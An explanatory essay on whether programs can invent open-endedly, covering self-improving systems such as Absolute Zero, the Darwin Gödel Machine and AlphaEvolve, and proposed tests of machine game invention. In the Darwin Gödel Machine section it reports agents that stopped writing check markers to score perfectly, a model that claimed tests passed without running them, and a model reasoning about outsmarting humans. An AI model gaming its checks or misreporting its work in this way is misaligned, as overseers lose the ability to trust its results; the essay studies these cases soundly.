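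Wiggins starts from a universe of all possible concepts and describes a creative system by three sets of rules. R determines which concepts belong to the space, T determines how the system moves through it, and E evaluates what it finds. Because R can itself be written down, its possible versions form another space, which a system can search with its own T and E. Transformational creativity is then exploratory creativity in this second space. EURISKO attempted roughly this when it revised its heuristics.

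The four-entry rule language for noughts and crosses shows how this works:

| | Searching for a game | Searching for a rule language |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | (3, 3, 3, wins), (15, 15, 5, wins) and so on | The four-entry language and variants of it |
| A typical step | Change one entry | Add or remove a kind of entry |
| Evaluation | Simulated play | The best game found in the language |

Every step in extending the language is mechanical. Suppose the upper search adds a fifth entry, which states whether players remove surrounded stones. The language now describes 27,436 games instead of 13,718, half of which the old language could not express. The program searches the new language for a while, and if the best game it finds scores 0.7, compared with 0.6 for the best game in the old language, it keeps the new entry.

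Such a search takes a lot of computing time, because testing each language requires a full search for games. If each search took two weeks, like Ludi's, trying 100 languages one after another would take nearly four years.

Evaluating the new space is a harder problem. Suppose the scoring formula rewards games in which players repeatedly come close to completing a line. It would give Go a score of zero, so the program might discard the capture rule just when it had become useful. The program could also revise the formula, but it would need a way to compare formulas. If it chose the formula under which its games scored highest, it would soon settle on one that gave every game the maximum score.

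Adding another level only moves this problem to the new level. Like EURISKO, the system needs a standard that it cannot rewrite, such as an experiment, a proof or people's reactions to a game. Human inventors depend on outside standards too. Boole could check his algebra of logic against the accepted syllogisms, and Russell found a contradiction in Frege's system.

The upper search also needs a notation for describing rule languages, and somebody has to choose it. Wiggins therefore removes one reason to think that algorithms cannot achieve transformational creativity, but does not make it easier to achieve.

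### Novel and learnable

To decide whether anyone has a good algorithm for open-ended invention, one has to know what would count. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, propose a formal definition. All of them worked at Google DeepMind. They imagine an observer who sees the things a system produces, one after another, and tries to predict later ones. Write ℓ(t, T) for the observer's expected error in predicting item T after seeing the first t items. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

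- **Novelty.** For every t and every later T, there is a still later item T′ with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T). Something harder to predict is always on its way.
- **Learnability.** Whenever t < t′ < T, ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T). Seeing more items makes a later item easier to predict.

Suppose a program publishes a series of games and a player tries to guess the rules of future ones. The player's errors might look like this:

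| Games seen so far | Error for game 10 | Error for game 20 | Error for game 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 | 8 |
| 9 | 2 | 4 | 7 |

The errors rise from left to right, so the series is novel, and they fall from top to bottom, so it is learnable.

Hughes and colleagues use the example of a television to show why both conditions matter. A viewer watching random noise gradually learns how the noise is distributed, and then has nothing new to learn. If somebody keeps switching to unrelated channels, each change is new, but earlier channels do not help the viewer predict the next. Neither television is open-ended. Turing's series of ever stronger systems is not open-ended either for anyone who understands how it continues, because it soon stops being novel to them.

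Whether a program counts as open-ended depends on the observer. A mouse could not learn anything from a series of aircraft designs, an alien with vast knowledge of aviation might find nothing new in them, and an engineering student could find them both novel and learnable. The definition has no separate condition for being interesting or worthwhile, because the observer's measure of error is supposed to cover that. A player who tries to predict a game's rules and one who tries to predict how enjoyable it is could therefore disagree about the same program, so choosing the observer settles much of what an evaluator would otherwise have to judge.

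It also relates to Turing's point about surprise. An observer with unlimited time and computing power could eventually work out any fixed program that uses no randomness and predict everything it would ever produce, so no such program would be open-ended for that observer. People have limited time and computing power, so such a program could still be open-ended for us.

By this definition, AlphaGo was open-ended during its training. Its successive versions played in ways that were new to experts. Players could learn from these versions, but later ones could still beat them. AlphaGo only played Go, however, so a system can meet the definition without inventing anything outside the space it was given. Hughes and colleagues call AlphaGo's abilities narrow.

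They also discuss AdA, an agent that learned to solve tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world. The world allowed 25 billion task variants, but new abilities began to level off after about a month of training. They count AdA as open-ended only over that period.

Language models trained on a fixed collection of data are not open-ended to an observer who can model the same data, because that observer eventually has nothing left to learn from them. They may still seem open-ended to people, who cannot remember that much. This does not apply to systems that run experiments and learn from the results. In 2024 Hughes and colleagues thought that combining language models with such methods might take only a few more steps. This was a forecast by people working on the problem, who had no general system to demonstrate it.

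### Searching without an objective

The computer scientists Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman have a different explanation of why programs stop producing new things. They argue in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015) that ambitious objectives mislead a search. As Budd and Scarfe summarise Stanley's view, the steps that lead to a great result often look nothing like it, so a program that keeps only what seems closer to its goal will discard them. YouTube, for example, started as a video dating site. Stanley recommends searching for novelty instead of pursuing an objective.

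A program called POET provides some experimental support. It keeps changing a set of simulated terrains, trains an agent on each and occasionally moves agents from one terrain to another. According to Hughes and colleagues, its agents eventually mastered terrains that direct training could not solve, because they had first learned what they needed on other terrains. But POET, unlike a program that invents games, had an exact test, because it could measure how well each agent coped with its terrain.

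The history of logic only partly supports Stanley and Lehman's argument. Frege's quantifiers became far more important than his original aim of reducing arithmetic to logic, so they look like a stepping stone to work he had not planned. But he probably would not have developed them without a definite goal, and Boole had one too. These examples support keeping unexpected by-products more than they support abandoning objectives.

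A program that searches for novelty still needs an evaluator to decide which differences matter, because almost every random set of rules is new but useless. People usually provide the criteria, as they did when they chose the features for GAVEL's map of games. Hughes and colleagues warn that an open-ended system in mathematics might end up producing obscure theorems. They want people to be able to steer it towards useful ones, but say that nobody yet knows how to do this without making the system less open-ended.

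Simulated evolution has had similar trouble. In a program called Avida, small digital organisms compete and reproduce, and some have evolved into parasites or predators. Yet Roli and colleagues report that such simulations always stop becoming more complex at some point. They see this as evidence that algorithms cannot evolve without limit. The result is equally consistent with nobody having found a good enough algorithm, because a few decades of experiments cover very few of the possible programs.

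Researchers can often identify what limited a system's progress. AdA needed more varied tasks and a larger neural network, and POET would stop once its agents could handle every terrain its notation could describe. More computing power can support a larger network, and a richer notation can describe more terrains. But a program that invents its own tasks must also select the ones worth doing, and no one has yet shown how to make that selection reliable over a long run without human help.

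## What is invented when AI systems improve themselves

A program that sets its own tasks needs a way to choose which ones are worth doing. For one kind of task, researchers have found a one-line rule, and a language model trained with it got better at mathematics and programming. Other recent systems rewrite their own code or speed up the training of the models that run them. Their improvement is measurable, so we can check what each system had to invent to improve and what people had already decided.

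### A model that sets its own exercises

AI companies often train language models on problems with checkable answers. The model attempts a problem, a program checks the result, and training reinforces whatever led to correct answers. People normally have to write or collect the problems, but in *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) the model made them up.

One model plays two roles. As the proposer, it writes a short program in the language Python and an input for it. Python runs the program and records the output. As the solver, the same model then has to work out whichever part is missing:

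- **The output.** The solver sees the program and the input and predicts the result.
- **The input.** It sees the program and the output and looks for an input that produces it.
- **The program.** It sees some inputs and outputs with a short description, and writes a program that must also work on examples it has not seen.

One program that the model invented computes the running totals of a list of numbers, looks for two that differ by a given target, and returns the earlier one. The solver had to find a list and a target for which the program returns 1. It first tried the list 1, 2 with a target of 1, but the running totals are 1 and 3, which differ by 2. After several more attempts it tried 2, −1, 1 with the same target. The running totals of this list are 2, 1 and 2. The last two differ by 1, so the program returns the earlier of them, which is 1. The proposer had used a different input,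 but the solver's answer was also correct because the program returned 1 when run on it in Python.

The solver earns 1 point for a correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on how often the solver succeeds. If s is the share of successful attempts, then

reward for the task = 1 − s, or 0 if the solver always fails or always succeeds.

Suppose the solver makes eight attempts at each task:

| Successful attempts | Reward for the proposer |
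|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 0.125 |
| 8 | 0 |

Zhao and colleagues want tasks of moderate difficulty, and their formula favours these on average, even though it gives the highest reward for a task that the solver gets right only once in eight attempts. Very hard tasks usually end in eight failures, which bring no reward. If the solver has a probability p of success at each attempt, the average reward is (1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸. This is largest when p is about 0.26, so the proposer does best with tasks that the solver gets right about a quarter of the time. As the solver improves, these tasks become too easy and the proposer has to find harder ones.

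People fixed everything else, including the programming language (Python), the three kinds of exercise and the reward. They excluded programs that crash, use certain risky software packages, or give different outputs when Python runs them twice. This last rule meant the model could not set a task that involves rolling dice. They started the process with a single program that returns its input unchanged. The proposer also receives a few earlier tasks, with an instruction to write something different.

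### How much the invented tasks helped

The best-known result comes from a version of the Qwen language model that already specialised in code. Its average score on mathematics tests rose from 23.9 to 39.1 per cent, although it had practised only on programs, and its average on programming tests rose from 56.6 to 61.6. The mean of its two new averages was 50.4, compared with 48.6 for the best comparable model, which had trained on 57,000 problems collected by people.

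That comparison makes the invented tasks look better than they were, because the two models had different starting points. When Zhao and colleagues started from the same general-purpose Qwen model as their competitor, their trained model scored only 46.8, still slightly better than the 46.3 of another model that had learned from human problems. With Llama, a model from Meta, invented tasks raised the average from 16.0 to 19.2, compared with 20.5 for human problems. So the invented tasks were about as useful as human ones, which is impressive because nobody had to write them.

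The "zero" in the name refers only to this stage of training. Qwen had already trained on a huge amount of human text and code, from which it had learned what a programming puzzle looks like. Minimo, the program that stated and proved its own conjectures, began with random weights and made much less progress. Larger models gained more from inventing tasks. Among the versions specialised in code, the smallest gained 5.7 points and the largest 13.2.

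In a further experiment, Zhao and colleagues separated inventing tasks from learning to invent better ones. They stopped rewarding the proposer but let it continue to write tasks, and the average fell from 46.8 to 45.4. The untrained model had scored 39.8, so the system kept 5.6 of its 7 points of improvement without any training in what makes a good task. Reducing the variety of tasks lowered the average more, to 43.8 when the proposer no longer saw earlier tasks and to 43.3 with only the missing-output exercises.

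Inventing problems therefore helped this system improve itself, though the model did not need to get much better at inventing them. Its tasks also had to meet a lower standard than a game or a conjecture. An exercise only has to teach the solver something before it becomes too easy, even if nobody else would want to try it. Minimo's needlessly long conjectures were useful practice for the same reason.

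The training led the Llama version to write in its reasoning that it aimed to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues call this an "uh-oh moment". They acknowledge that they did not work out how to manage such a system safely, and conclude that it needs oversight even if people no longer write its tasks.

### An agent that rewrites its own program

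Absolute Zero changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine what it writes. Another approach is to keep the weights fixed and change the ordinary program that gives the model instructions and tools.

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a Gödel machine, a program that would change any part of its own code once it had proved that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are not feasible in practice. For example, a seemingly helpful new tool for running tests might make a model perform worse if the model is used to a different one. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces the proof with an experiment.

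Their system started with one simple coding agent, made up of a language model and a Python program. The model was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and it stayed the same throughout. The agent had one tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files. The system then repeated these steps:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
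2. The parent examines the records of its own test results and proposes a new feature.
3. It writes the feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts ten programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it goes on to fifty more, and the strongest agents attempt 200 in all.
5. The new agent joins the archive if it works and can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

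The changes were practical. The original editing tool could only overwrite a whole file, which is awkward for correcting one line. A descendant gave itself a tool that replaces a single passage, and only if that passage occurs exactly once. Later agents made several attempts at a task and had a language model choose the best. These ideas are familiar to any programmer, but the system reinvented them without being told which ones it lacked.

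After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real faults in published software. The first agent had solved 20 per cent. In a separate run, the score on Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages, rose from 14 to 38 per cent.

The Polyglot figure comes from the 50 tasks that the search used. On the full benchmark, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The 50 per cent score on SWE-bench may also be too high, because those tasks guided the search too and the highest scores are partly luck, as with GAVEL's games.

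Tests on unfamiliar material show that most of the improvement was real. The agent from the SWE-bench run solved 28.9 per cent of the tasks in Polyglot, which it had never seen, about twice as many as the first agent. The agent from the Polyglot run made a smaller gain on SWE-bench, from 20 to 24.5 per cent. When Zhang and colleagues ran the SWE-bench agent with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it scored 59.5 per cent on SWE-bench, compared with 19 per cent for the first agent with the same model.

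### Whether better agents made better changes

Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that repairs software well should also be good at modifying its own software, since both are programming. They tested part of this assumption by comparing their full system with a version in which the original agent made all the changes to later agents. That version's scores rose at first but soon levelled off, while the full system continued to improve. This suggests that some of the full system's gains came from agents that had become better at making changes.

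The archive helped too. In a version that always built on its latest agent, one bad change made every later improvement harder. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent had scored worse than their parents. A search that kept only improvements would have discarded them, which supports Stanley and Lehman's argument about stepping stones. However, the system had a fixed objective, which determined the agents it was most likely to build on.

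The agents could not change the language model, the tests, or the rules for choosing parents and keeping offspring. Zhang and colleagues write that a coding agent could in principle edit these rules, since they are also code. But testing each new rule would take a full search, as testing a new rule language for games does, and they expect this could require exponentially more computing power.

### A perfect score without a solution

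In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues this time gave the system the goal of stopping Claude from writing out an imaginary use of a tool instead of using the tool. Claude sometimes did this when it had a very long record to read. In one case it reported that six tests had passed, although it had not run any.

The researchers detected the fault by having the agent's program add special markers to the record whenever the model actually used a tool. If a marker appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool's output. Each agent attempted three tasks and received a score of up to 2.

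One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 with a partial solution. Agents in its lineage had learned to record tool use more carefully and to remove invented results from the text. Another agent scored 2 after only two changes. Against its instructions, it had stopped writing the markers, so the check could not find any in the model's text even though the model still invented tool results.

This resembles the EURISKO heuristic that took credit for other heuristics' discoveries. But here the researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents. They found that agents cheated more often when they could see the code. Hiding it did not prevent all cheating, because the agents still controlled the records that the code examined.

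Zhang and colleagues suggest that future systems might contain an unmodifiable part that can evaluate and stop the rest. The case of the missing markers shows that such a part would also need its own source of evidence.

### Letting the system change more

Researchers have since tried to relax some of these limits. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its tools while working on a task, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which changes how parents are chosen. The Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent's promise by its clade, the biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants, so an agent with a mediocre score can be a good parent if its descendants do well. People supplied this new concept of what makes an agent valuable.

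Hyperagents, another system from 2026, can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself. This makes it more like EURISKO, though a new procedure still has to do well on some test. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) attributes gains in several fields to this approach.

*SIA* (2026) describes a system that changes both a model's weights and the program around the model. In one experiment, it had to write faster graphics-chip code for an operation in AlphaFold2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. When the system changed only the program around the model, the code reached 1.14 times its original speed before progress stopped. After the system also began training the weights, the code reached 14.02 times its original speed.

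This suggests that an unchanging model can be a severe limit. But it is only one task, and training the weights came second, so it had extra time and could build on the earlier work. The evaluator was also about as simple as possible, since the score was 1,500 divided by the running time.

### AlphaEvolve and the training of its own models

Hassabis mentioned AlphaEvolve as a system that makes steady progress when it has a precise target. It searches for better programs, and some of the programs it has improved help train the language models it uses, which is an indirect form of self-optimisation.

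A user of AlphaEvolve describes the problem in ordinary language and supplies a starting program, which can be quite naive. The user typically supplies the evaluator too, as *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains. The system then selects a promising program from its database, asks a language model to edit it, runs the new version and stores its score. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the system uses a fast version of Gemini to produce many ideas and a stronger version to produce more considered ones. If there are several goals, such as speed and accuracy, the system keeps a separate score for each and randomly chooses which one to use when selecting the next program to edit. This prevents one goal from dominating the selection.

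Google reported these results from its own operations:

| What AlphaEvolve worked on | Reported gain |
|---|---|
| A matrix multiplication step in Gemini | 23% faster, which shortened Gemini's training by 1% |
| Code for attention, another step in such models | Up to 32.5% faster |
| Scheduling of jobs in data centres | Recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide |
| A circuit in a future AI chip | Removed unnecessary bits |

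Google reported these figures itself. At Google's scale, even the small percentages represent a great deal of computing power. The scheduling rule had been in use for more than a year when Google announced it, so this gain had lasted in practical use.

The first row also shows why such gains do not automatically build on one another. A step that runs 23 per cent faster takes 1/1.23, or about 81 per cent, of its previous time, a saving of 19 per cent. If this shortened the whole training by 1 per cent, the step must have taken up only about 5 per cent of it. AlphaEvolve could therefore never have cut the training time by more than about 5 per cent by speeding up this step, even if it had made the step instantaneous. Training a model slightly faster also does not make it better at finding the next saving. Ten further savings of 1 per cent each would shorten the training by less than 10 per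 cent.

The effect on people's time could be larger. Google DeepMind says optimising such a step used to take experts weeks and now takes days of automated experiments. If engineers can test many more ideas, some may produce better models as well as cheaper ones, but the announcement reports no measurements of this.

### Who finds out what the problem is

AlphaEvolve's mathematical results include a new way to multiply two 4 by 4 tables of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The usual method needs 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. In 1969 the German mathematician Volker Strassen found a method for 2 by 2 tables that needs seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it twice handles 4 by 4 tables with 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve also worked on more than 50 open problems and, again by the company's own account, matched the best known solution in about 75 per cent of cases and improved on it in 20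 per cent.

Google says that setting up most of these experiments took hours. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve, reports that experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and the rewards that would guide the system to valid solutions. Both accounts can be true, because an expert can write a first evaluator in an afternoon and then find that the best-scoring programs satisfy it in a way nobody wanted. Each unwanted solution reveals something the problem description left out.

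*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* uses a system based on AlphaEvolve to find better ways of searching for moves in many different games. A game-playing program combines a search method with knowledge about the game. If AlphaEvolve improves both as one program, the result tends to fit the quirks of individual games and does not carry over to others. A mediocre search method can also look good because it is paired with accurate knowledge.

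The researchers split the program in two and devised a measure for the search method alone:

amplification = (new method's result − standard method's result) / (best possible result − standard method's result)

Both methods use the same knowledge. If the standard method scores 0.6 out of 1 and the new one scores 0.7, the amplification is 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25, so the new method has closed a quarter of the remaining gap. The researchers also added automatic checks to reject programs that looked at information hidden from the player, such as an opponent's cards.

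The most consistent search method from these experiments ranked first against 15 established methods in all four groups of test games. Language models proposed the changes that led to it, but people had identified why the obvious approach failed and introduced the concept that made progress measurable. The new methods are ways of playing games rather than new games.

### AI systems doing AI research

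Companies now use their models for a much wider range of work on later models. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People supervised this work. Anthropic produced the figures itself, using its own models to rate the work. The company found no sustained doubling in the pace of development.

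These two findings are compatible, as a simple calculation shows. If the 26 per cent refers to working time, Claude finishes its share instantly, and the rest takes as long as before, then the work takes 74 per cent of the original time and is only about 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace in this way, Claude would have to do half the work. In practice it might also help with the remainder or allow projects that nobody would otherwise have tried, but a high share of the work does not by itself mean a similar increase in speed.

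Some independent evidence comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), in which Kirgis and colleagues gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. A further run on one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Two questions are far too few to estimate how often such agents fail, but they show that an agent can complete every technical step of a study without producing an answer that people who know the question will accept.

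These researchers had to read the result and judge it, because they could not write down in advance exactly what a good answer would be, as benchmark designers can. Their role was closer to that of players trying out a new game.

### When improvement would feed itself

Some economists and AI researchers have tried to work out what would happen if AI systems did research as well as people. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) examines a common model of this. Let A be the efficiency with which AI systems use computing power. If a company has a fixed number of computers, a doubling of A gives it twice as much artificial research labour. The rate at which A grows is then

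dA/dt = k × Aʳ, where r = 1 + λ − β.

λ measures how much additional researchers speed up progress, given that people working at the same time partly duplicate one another's work. If λ is 0.7, twice as many researchers make progress 2^0.7 ≈ 1.6 times as fast. β measures how quickly good ideas become harder to find as A grows. If β is 0.5, quadrupling A halves the percentage growth that a given research staff achieves.

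With these numbers, r is 1.2. Because r is greater than 1, growth keeps accelerating, and in the model A becomes infinite at a definite date. If β is 0.9 instead, r is 0.8 and growth is slower than exponential. When r is exactly 1, growth is exponential, like the steady progress in chip design that the 2010 essay described. Using the model doesn't require believing in infinite efficiency, since it could describe a period of rapid growth that later reaches a limit.

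Forethought argues that this model leaves out the generation time, which is how long one round of the loop takes. Growth can become infinite at a definite date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero. If every round takes a month, the total improvement after a year is finite, even if each improvement is ten times as large as the last. But if the first round takes a month and each later round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many improvements of the same size would fit into 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 months.

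A round of improvement includes testing as well as inventing. Checking the running time of a short program takes moments, but a search by the Darwin Gödel Machine took two weeks, and players needed years to find the winning opening in Yavalath. A system that had to wait for evaluations that slow could not keep shortening its rounds, however quickly it generated ideas. To do so, it would need a faster evaluator that was still reliable.

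The equation also assumes AI systems that can do research as well as people. Absolute Zero and AlphaEvolve do not show that such systems exist, because people made the tasks checkable beforehand, and the two cases that Kirgis and colleagues examined are some evidence against it.

### Improvement by fixed standards

The division of labour in the three systems from 2025 looks like this:

| System | What it came up with | What people had settled |
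|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | Exercises and ways of solving them | The kinds of exercise, the reward and the checker |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Tools and working methods for itself | The language model, the tests and the rules for selecting agents |
| AlphaEvolve | Faster programs and new mathematical constructions | The problem, the starting program and usually the evaluator |

The middle column contains real self-optimisation. The Darwin Gödel Machine made a large gain, as its agent went from solving one task in five to solving half with the same language model inside. The right-hand column has changed less since Ludi than the programs' abilities have. *Evolving Ensemble of Agents* (2026) notes that people still design the loop that surrounds code-evolving programs, even in systems that also evolve their search strategy.

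Absolute Zero comes closest to needing new questions, because without them the model would have had nothing to practise on. It could measure their difficulty mechanically, by counting how often it solved them. Experts chose AlphaEvolve's questions, and sometimes needed months to work out exactly what they were asking.

New concepts mattered most where an existing measure had stopped being useful. For example, researchers began judging an agent by its descendants, and separating a search method from knowledge of the game, after seeing what was wrong with simpler approaches. An AI system could probably propose such measures too, since language models are trained on so much writing about research methods, but it would still need an outside standard to choose between them.

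## What a successful test of game invention would show about self-optimisation

Researchers can measure whether a system has improved itself when its task has an exact score. The 2010 commenter had in mind a machine that invents something people enjoy, which is less direct evidence of self-improvement. Since 2001, others have proposed at least four tests of machine invention, with very different standards. A system could pass or fail each of them for reasons that have little to do with invention.

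### Two Lovelace tests

Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci (2001), in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, based a test on Ada Lovelace's remark that the Analytical Engine could not originate anything. They disliked the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in a written conversation, because it encourages programmers to trick the judges. A program passes their Lovelace test if it produces something by a process it can repeat (so a hardware fault does not count) and its designer cannot explain how.

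In the Mind Matters News interview *What AI Machines Won't Be Able to Achieve*, Selmer Bringsjord added that the work must be remarkable and must not derive from what came before. He thinks AlphaGo fails, partly because a perfect strategy for Go exists and a program that only follows an algorithm is not creative. Mathematicians know that a perfect strategy exists, but nobody knows what it is, and AlphaGo did not use it. Every program also follows an algorithm, so by this reasoning no program could pass.

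Whether a program meets the 2001 conditions depends on what counts as explaining its output. Ludi fails because Browne can explain how it arrived at Yavalath, although he could not have predicted the game. The designers of a language model can describe its training but usually can't say why it wrote one sentence and not another. Bringsjord accepts the description of the training as an explanation, so the model fails too. If he required an explanation of each sentence, language models would meet the conditions every day, even when the writing was bad, so a designer's inability to explain an output is a poor measure of a program's creativity.

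*The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence* (Riedl, 2014) proposes a more practical alternative to the original Lovelace Test, noting the criticism that nothing can pass the original. A human evaluator chooses a type of work and a set of constraints. Riedl's example is a story in which aliens abduct a boy and a girl saves the world with the help of a talking cat. For a game, the constraints might be that it uses only coins, takes ten minutes and punishes greed. The program passes if the evaluator agrees that the result meets the constraints. A referee can veto demands that would be unrealistic for an average person.

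Each evaluator's first challenge has one constraint, the second has two, and so on until the program fails. Suppose the program first fails at one evaluator's fourth challenge, another's sixth and a third's eighth. Riedl's formula averages these numbers and gives a score of 6. He calls this the mean number of challenges passed, but the formula also counts the failed challenges, so the mean number passed is 5. Researchers can use the score to compare programs, but Riedl sets no threshold for calling one intelligent.

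The survey *Creativity and Machine Learning* (2021) lists the large amount of human work as a drawback of Riedl's test. The fact that people set every problem matters more for the 2010 question. Riedl also ignores quality and expects only amateur work, so a tedious game passes if it meets the constraints. A high score would show that a program can follow complicated instructions flexibly. Current language models would probably do well, since companies train them to do that.

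### A game as interesting as chess

Loukides (2017), in *Can AI create a new game?*, came much closer to the commenter's idea by challenging researchers to build a program that invents a game as interesting as chess or Go. Noughts and crosses would not be good enough, but draughts or Othello would. He also allowed card games and video games, but excluded obvious variants of existing games because he wanted something "completely, shockingly new".

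The exclusion of obvious variants is hard to apply. Yavalath is four-in-a-row with one extra rule, but that rule changes the whole game. Chess took its modern form in the late fifteenth century, when players gave the queen and bishop longer moves. Judges at the time could have rejected it as an obvious variant of the older game.

Loukides recognised that defining "interesting" might be the hardest part. He noted that rewarding a program for beating people would be irrelevant, because the game is what needs judging, and asked how anyone could reward originality. He also expected the inventing program to beat any human easily, which would make it harder for the program to find rules that keep human players evenly matched. His challenge has no procedure for deciding who has met it, so enthusiasts could declare success too early, or sceptics might never accept it.

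### The Einstein test and models trained on old texts

In what Hassabis calls the Einstein test, a system would have to rediscover general relativity. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* gives the cutoff for the training material as 1911. The known answer avoids disputes about taste, since physicists could check whether the system's theory was equivalent to Einstein's. It would be harder to ensure that the system had not already seen the answer.

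Several groups have trained language models only on old texts. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English texts published before 1931. They filtered out documents that seemed too modern, but some got through, perhaps because of a wrong date or a later editor's introduction. The model still produced information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. They also used a modern Claude model to judge its answers during a later stage of training, which can introduce modern habits.

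Talkie cannot be used for Hassabis's test, because general relativity was already famous by 1930. Levine and colleagues suggest testing such models on later inventions, including the machines that Turing described in 1936. Turing's machines would suit the question about formal systems well, because they are a formal system for computation, which mathematicians had previously found hard to define.

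Talkie is a long way from such an invention. Given examples of Python programs, it could write a few correct ones, but they were all single lines or small changes to the examples. When shown a program that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. This suggests that it had some grasp of inverse operations, which is impressive for a model that had read almost nothing about computers.

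Other models have earlier training cutoffs. *GPT-1905* has only 3.3 billion parameters and was trained on texts published before 1905, the year of special relativity. A related model, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, was further trained to explain why nineteenth-century physics cannot account for certain observations, such as the photoelectric effect. Someone who knew the later history chose those observations, so the model was trained on anomalies that had already been identified for it, whereas physicists of the time had to work out for themselves which anomalies mattered.

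Nobody seems to have shown that a model trained only on old texts can derive general relativity. If one appeared to do so, researchers would have to rule out leaks of later text into its training data. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes one check that uses questions about 2,344 historical events. Questions about events before the cutoff date measure the model's knowledge, and correct answers about later events indicate a leak. But a model could miss every later event in the list and still have been trained on one modern paragraph about curved space.

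Another approach is to take an ordinary model and disguise the problem. In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), researchers gave a fairly small language model pairs of rival explanations, such as dark energy and grey dust, and asked which of the two was a reinterpretation of the evidence. The model was right 87 per cent of the time when it saw the real names, but only 48 per cent when the researchers had renamed everything, no better than guessing. However, it was right all twelve times on special relativity even without the names, because the formula (1 − v²)^(−1/2) is recognisable whatever the letters are called. So a model could pass a disguised test in the field Hassabis chose by relying on memory.

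Failing the Einstein test would mean little, because almost every physicist of 1911 would have failed it too. According to NewsNowGR's *Το Τεστ του Αϊνστάιν στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, Elon Musk similarly objected that a system able to do what Einstein did would be far beyond general human intelligence, so the test defines superintelligence.

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, suggests testing a model on a discovery too recent to be in its training data. An unsolved problem would be safer still, but there would be no known answer to compare with the model's. In November 2026 the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran published a new approach to quantum gravity that he had developed with GPT-6 Astra, using about 400 million tokens (fragments of text). IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) reports that one physicist pointed out problems the AI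 had introduced, and that the mathematical physicist Peter Woit called the work a publicity stunt. Even if the theory is right, it will be hard to tell how much of it the model invented.

### A fairer test

A game test avoids some of these problems. Strangers can judge a game in an evening, and the inventor does not need to be an Einstein. A fair test might work like this:

1. The organisers give every entrant the same short brief, for example a game for two that needs only a board and plain pieces and has rules that fit on one page. They do not supply a rule language or an evaluator.
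2. Each team lists everything that people contributed to its system, including keywords, scoring formulas, example games and players' reviews.
3. The system submits three games, together with a record of everything it discarded. Nobody on the team may choose among its ideas.
4. Professional designers submit three unpublished games each for the same brief. A simple program also submits three playable games drawn at random from the system's rule language, if it has one.
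5. Experts search existing collections for earlier versions, comparing positions and moves as well as wording.
6. One editor rewrites all the rules in the same style. Players try a machine's game and a person's game in random order, without knowing which is which, and say which they would rather play again.
7. Clubs receive copies of all the games. A year later, the organisers count how many people still play each one, and strong players report any winning strategy they have found.

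The limit in step 3 matters because choosing among games can be most of the work of inventing a good one. Suppose one in twenty of a system's games is excellent by luck. Three submissions will include at least one excellent game about 14 per cent of the time, since 1 − 0.95³ ≈ 0.14. With a hundred games the figure is over 99 per cent, but the person who plays them all and picks the best has done the judging. The program may discard any number of games, provided it chooses which ones without human help.

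If players like the random games in step 4 almost as much as the system's own submissions, the people who wrote the rule language did most of the inventing. None of the evaluations of Ludi and GAVEL had human players compare the system's games with random ones.

Small groups of players would not be enough for step 6. If 100 pairs of players each compared a machine's game with a professional one, and half the pairs preferred each, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points either way. The organisers could then be fairly confident that at least 40 per cent of similar players would prefer the machine's game. That would be a reasonable standard for calling the machine's games competitive with professional ones.

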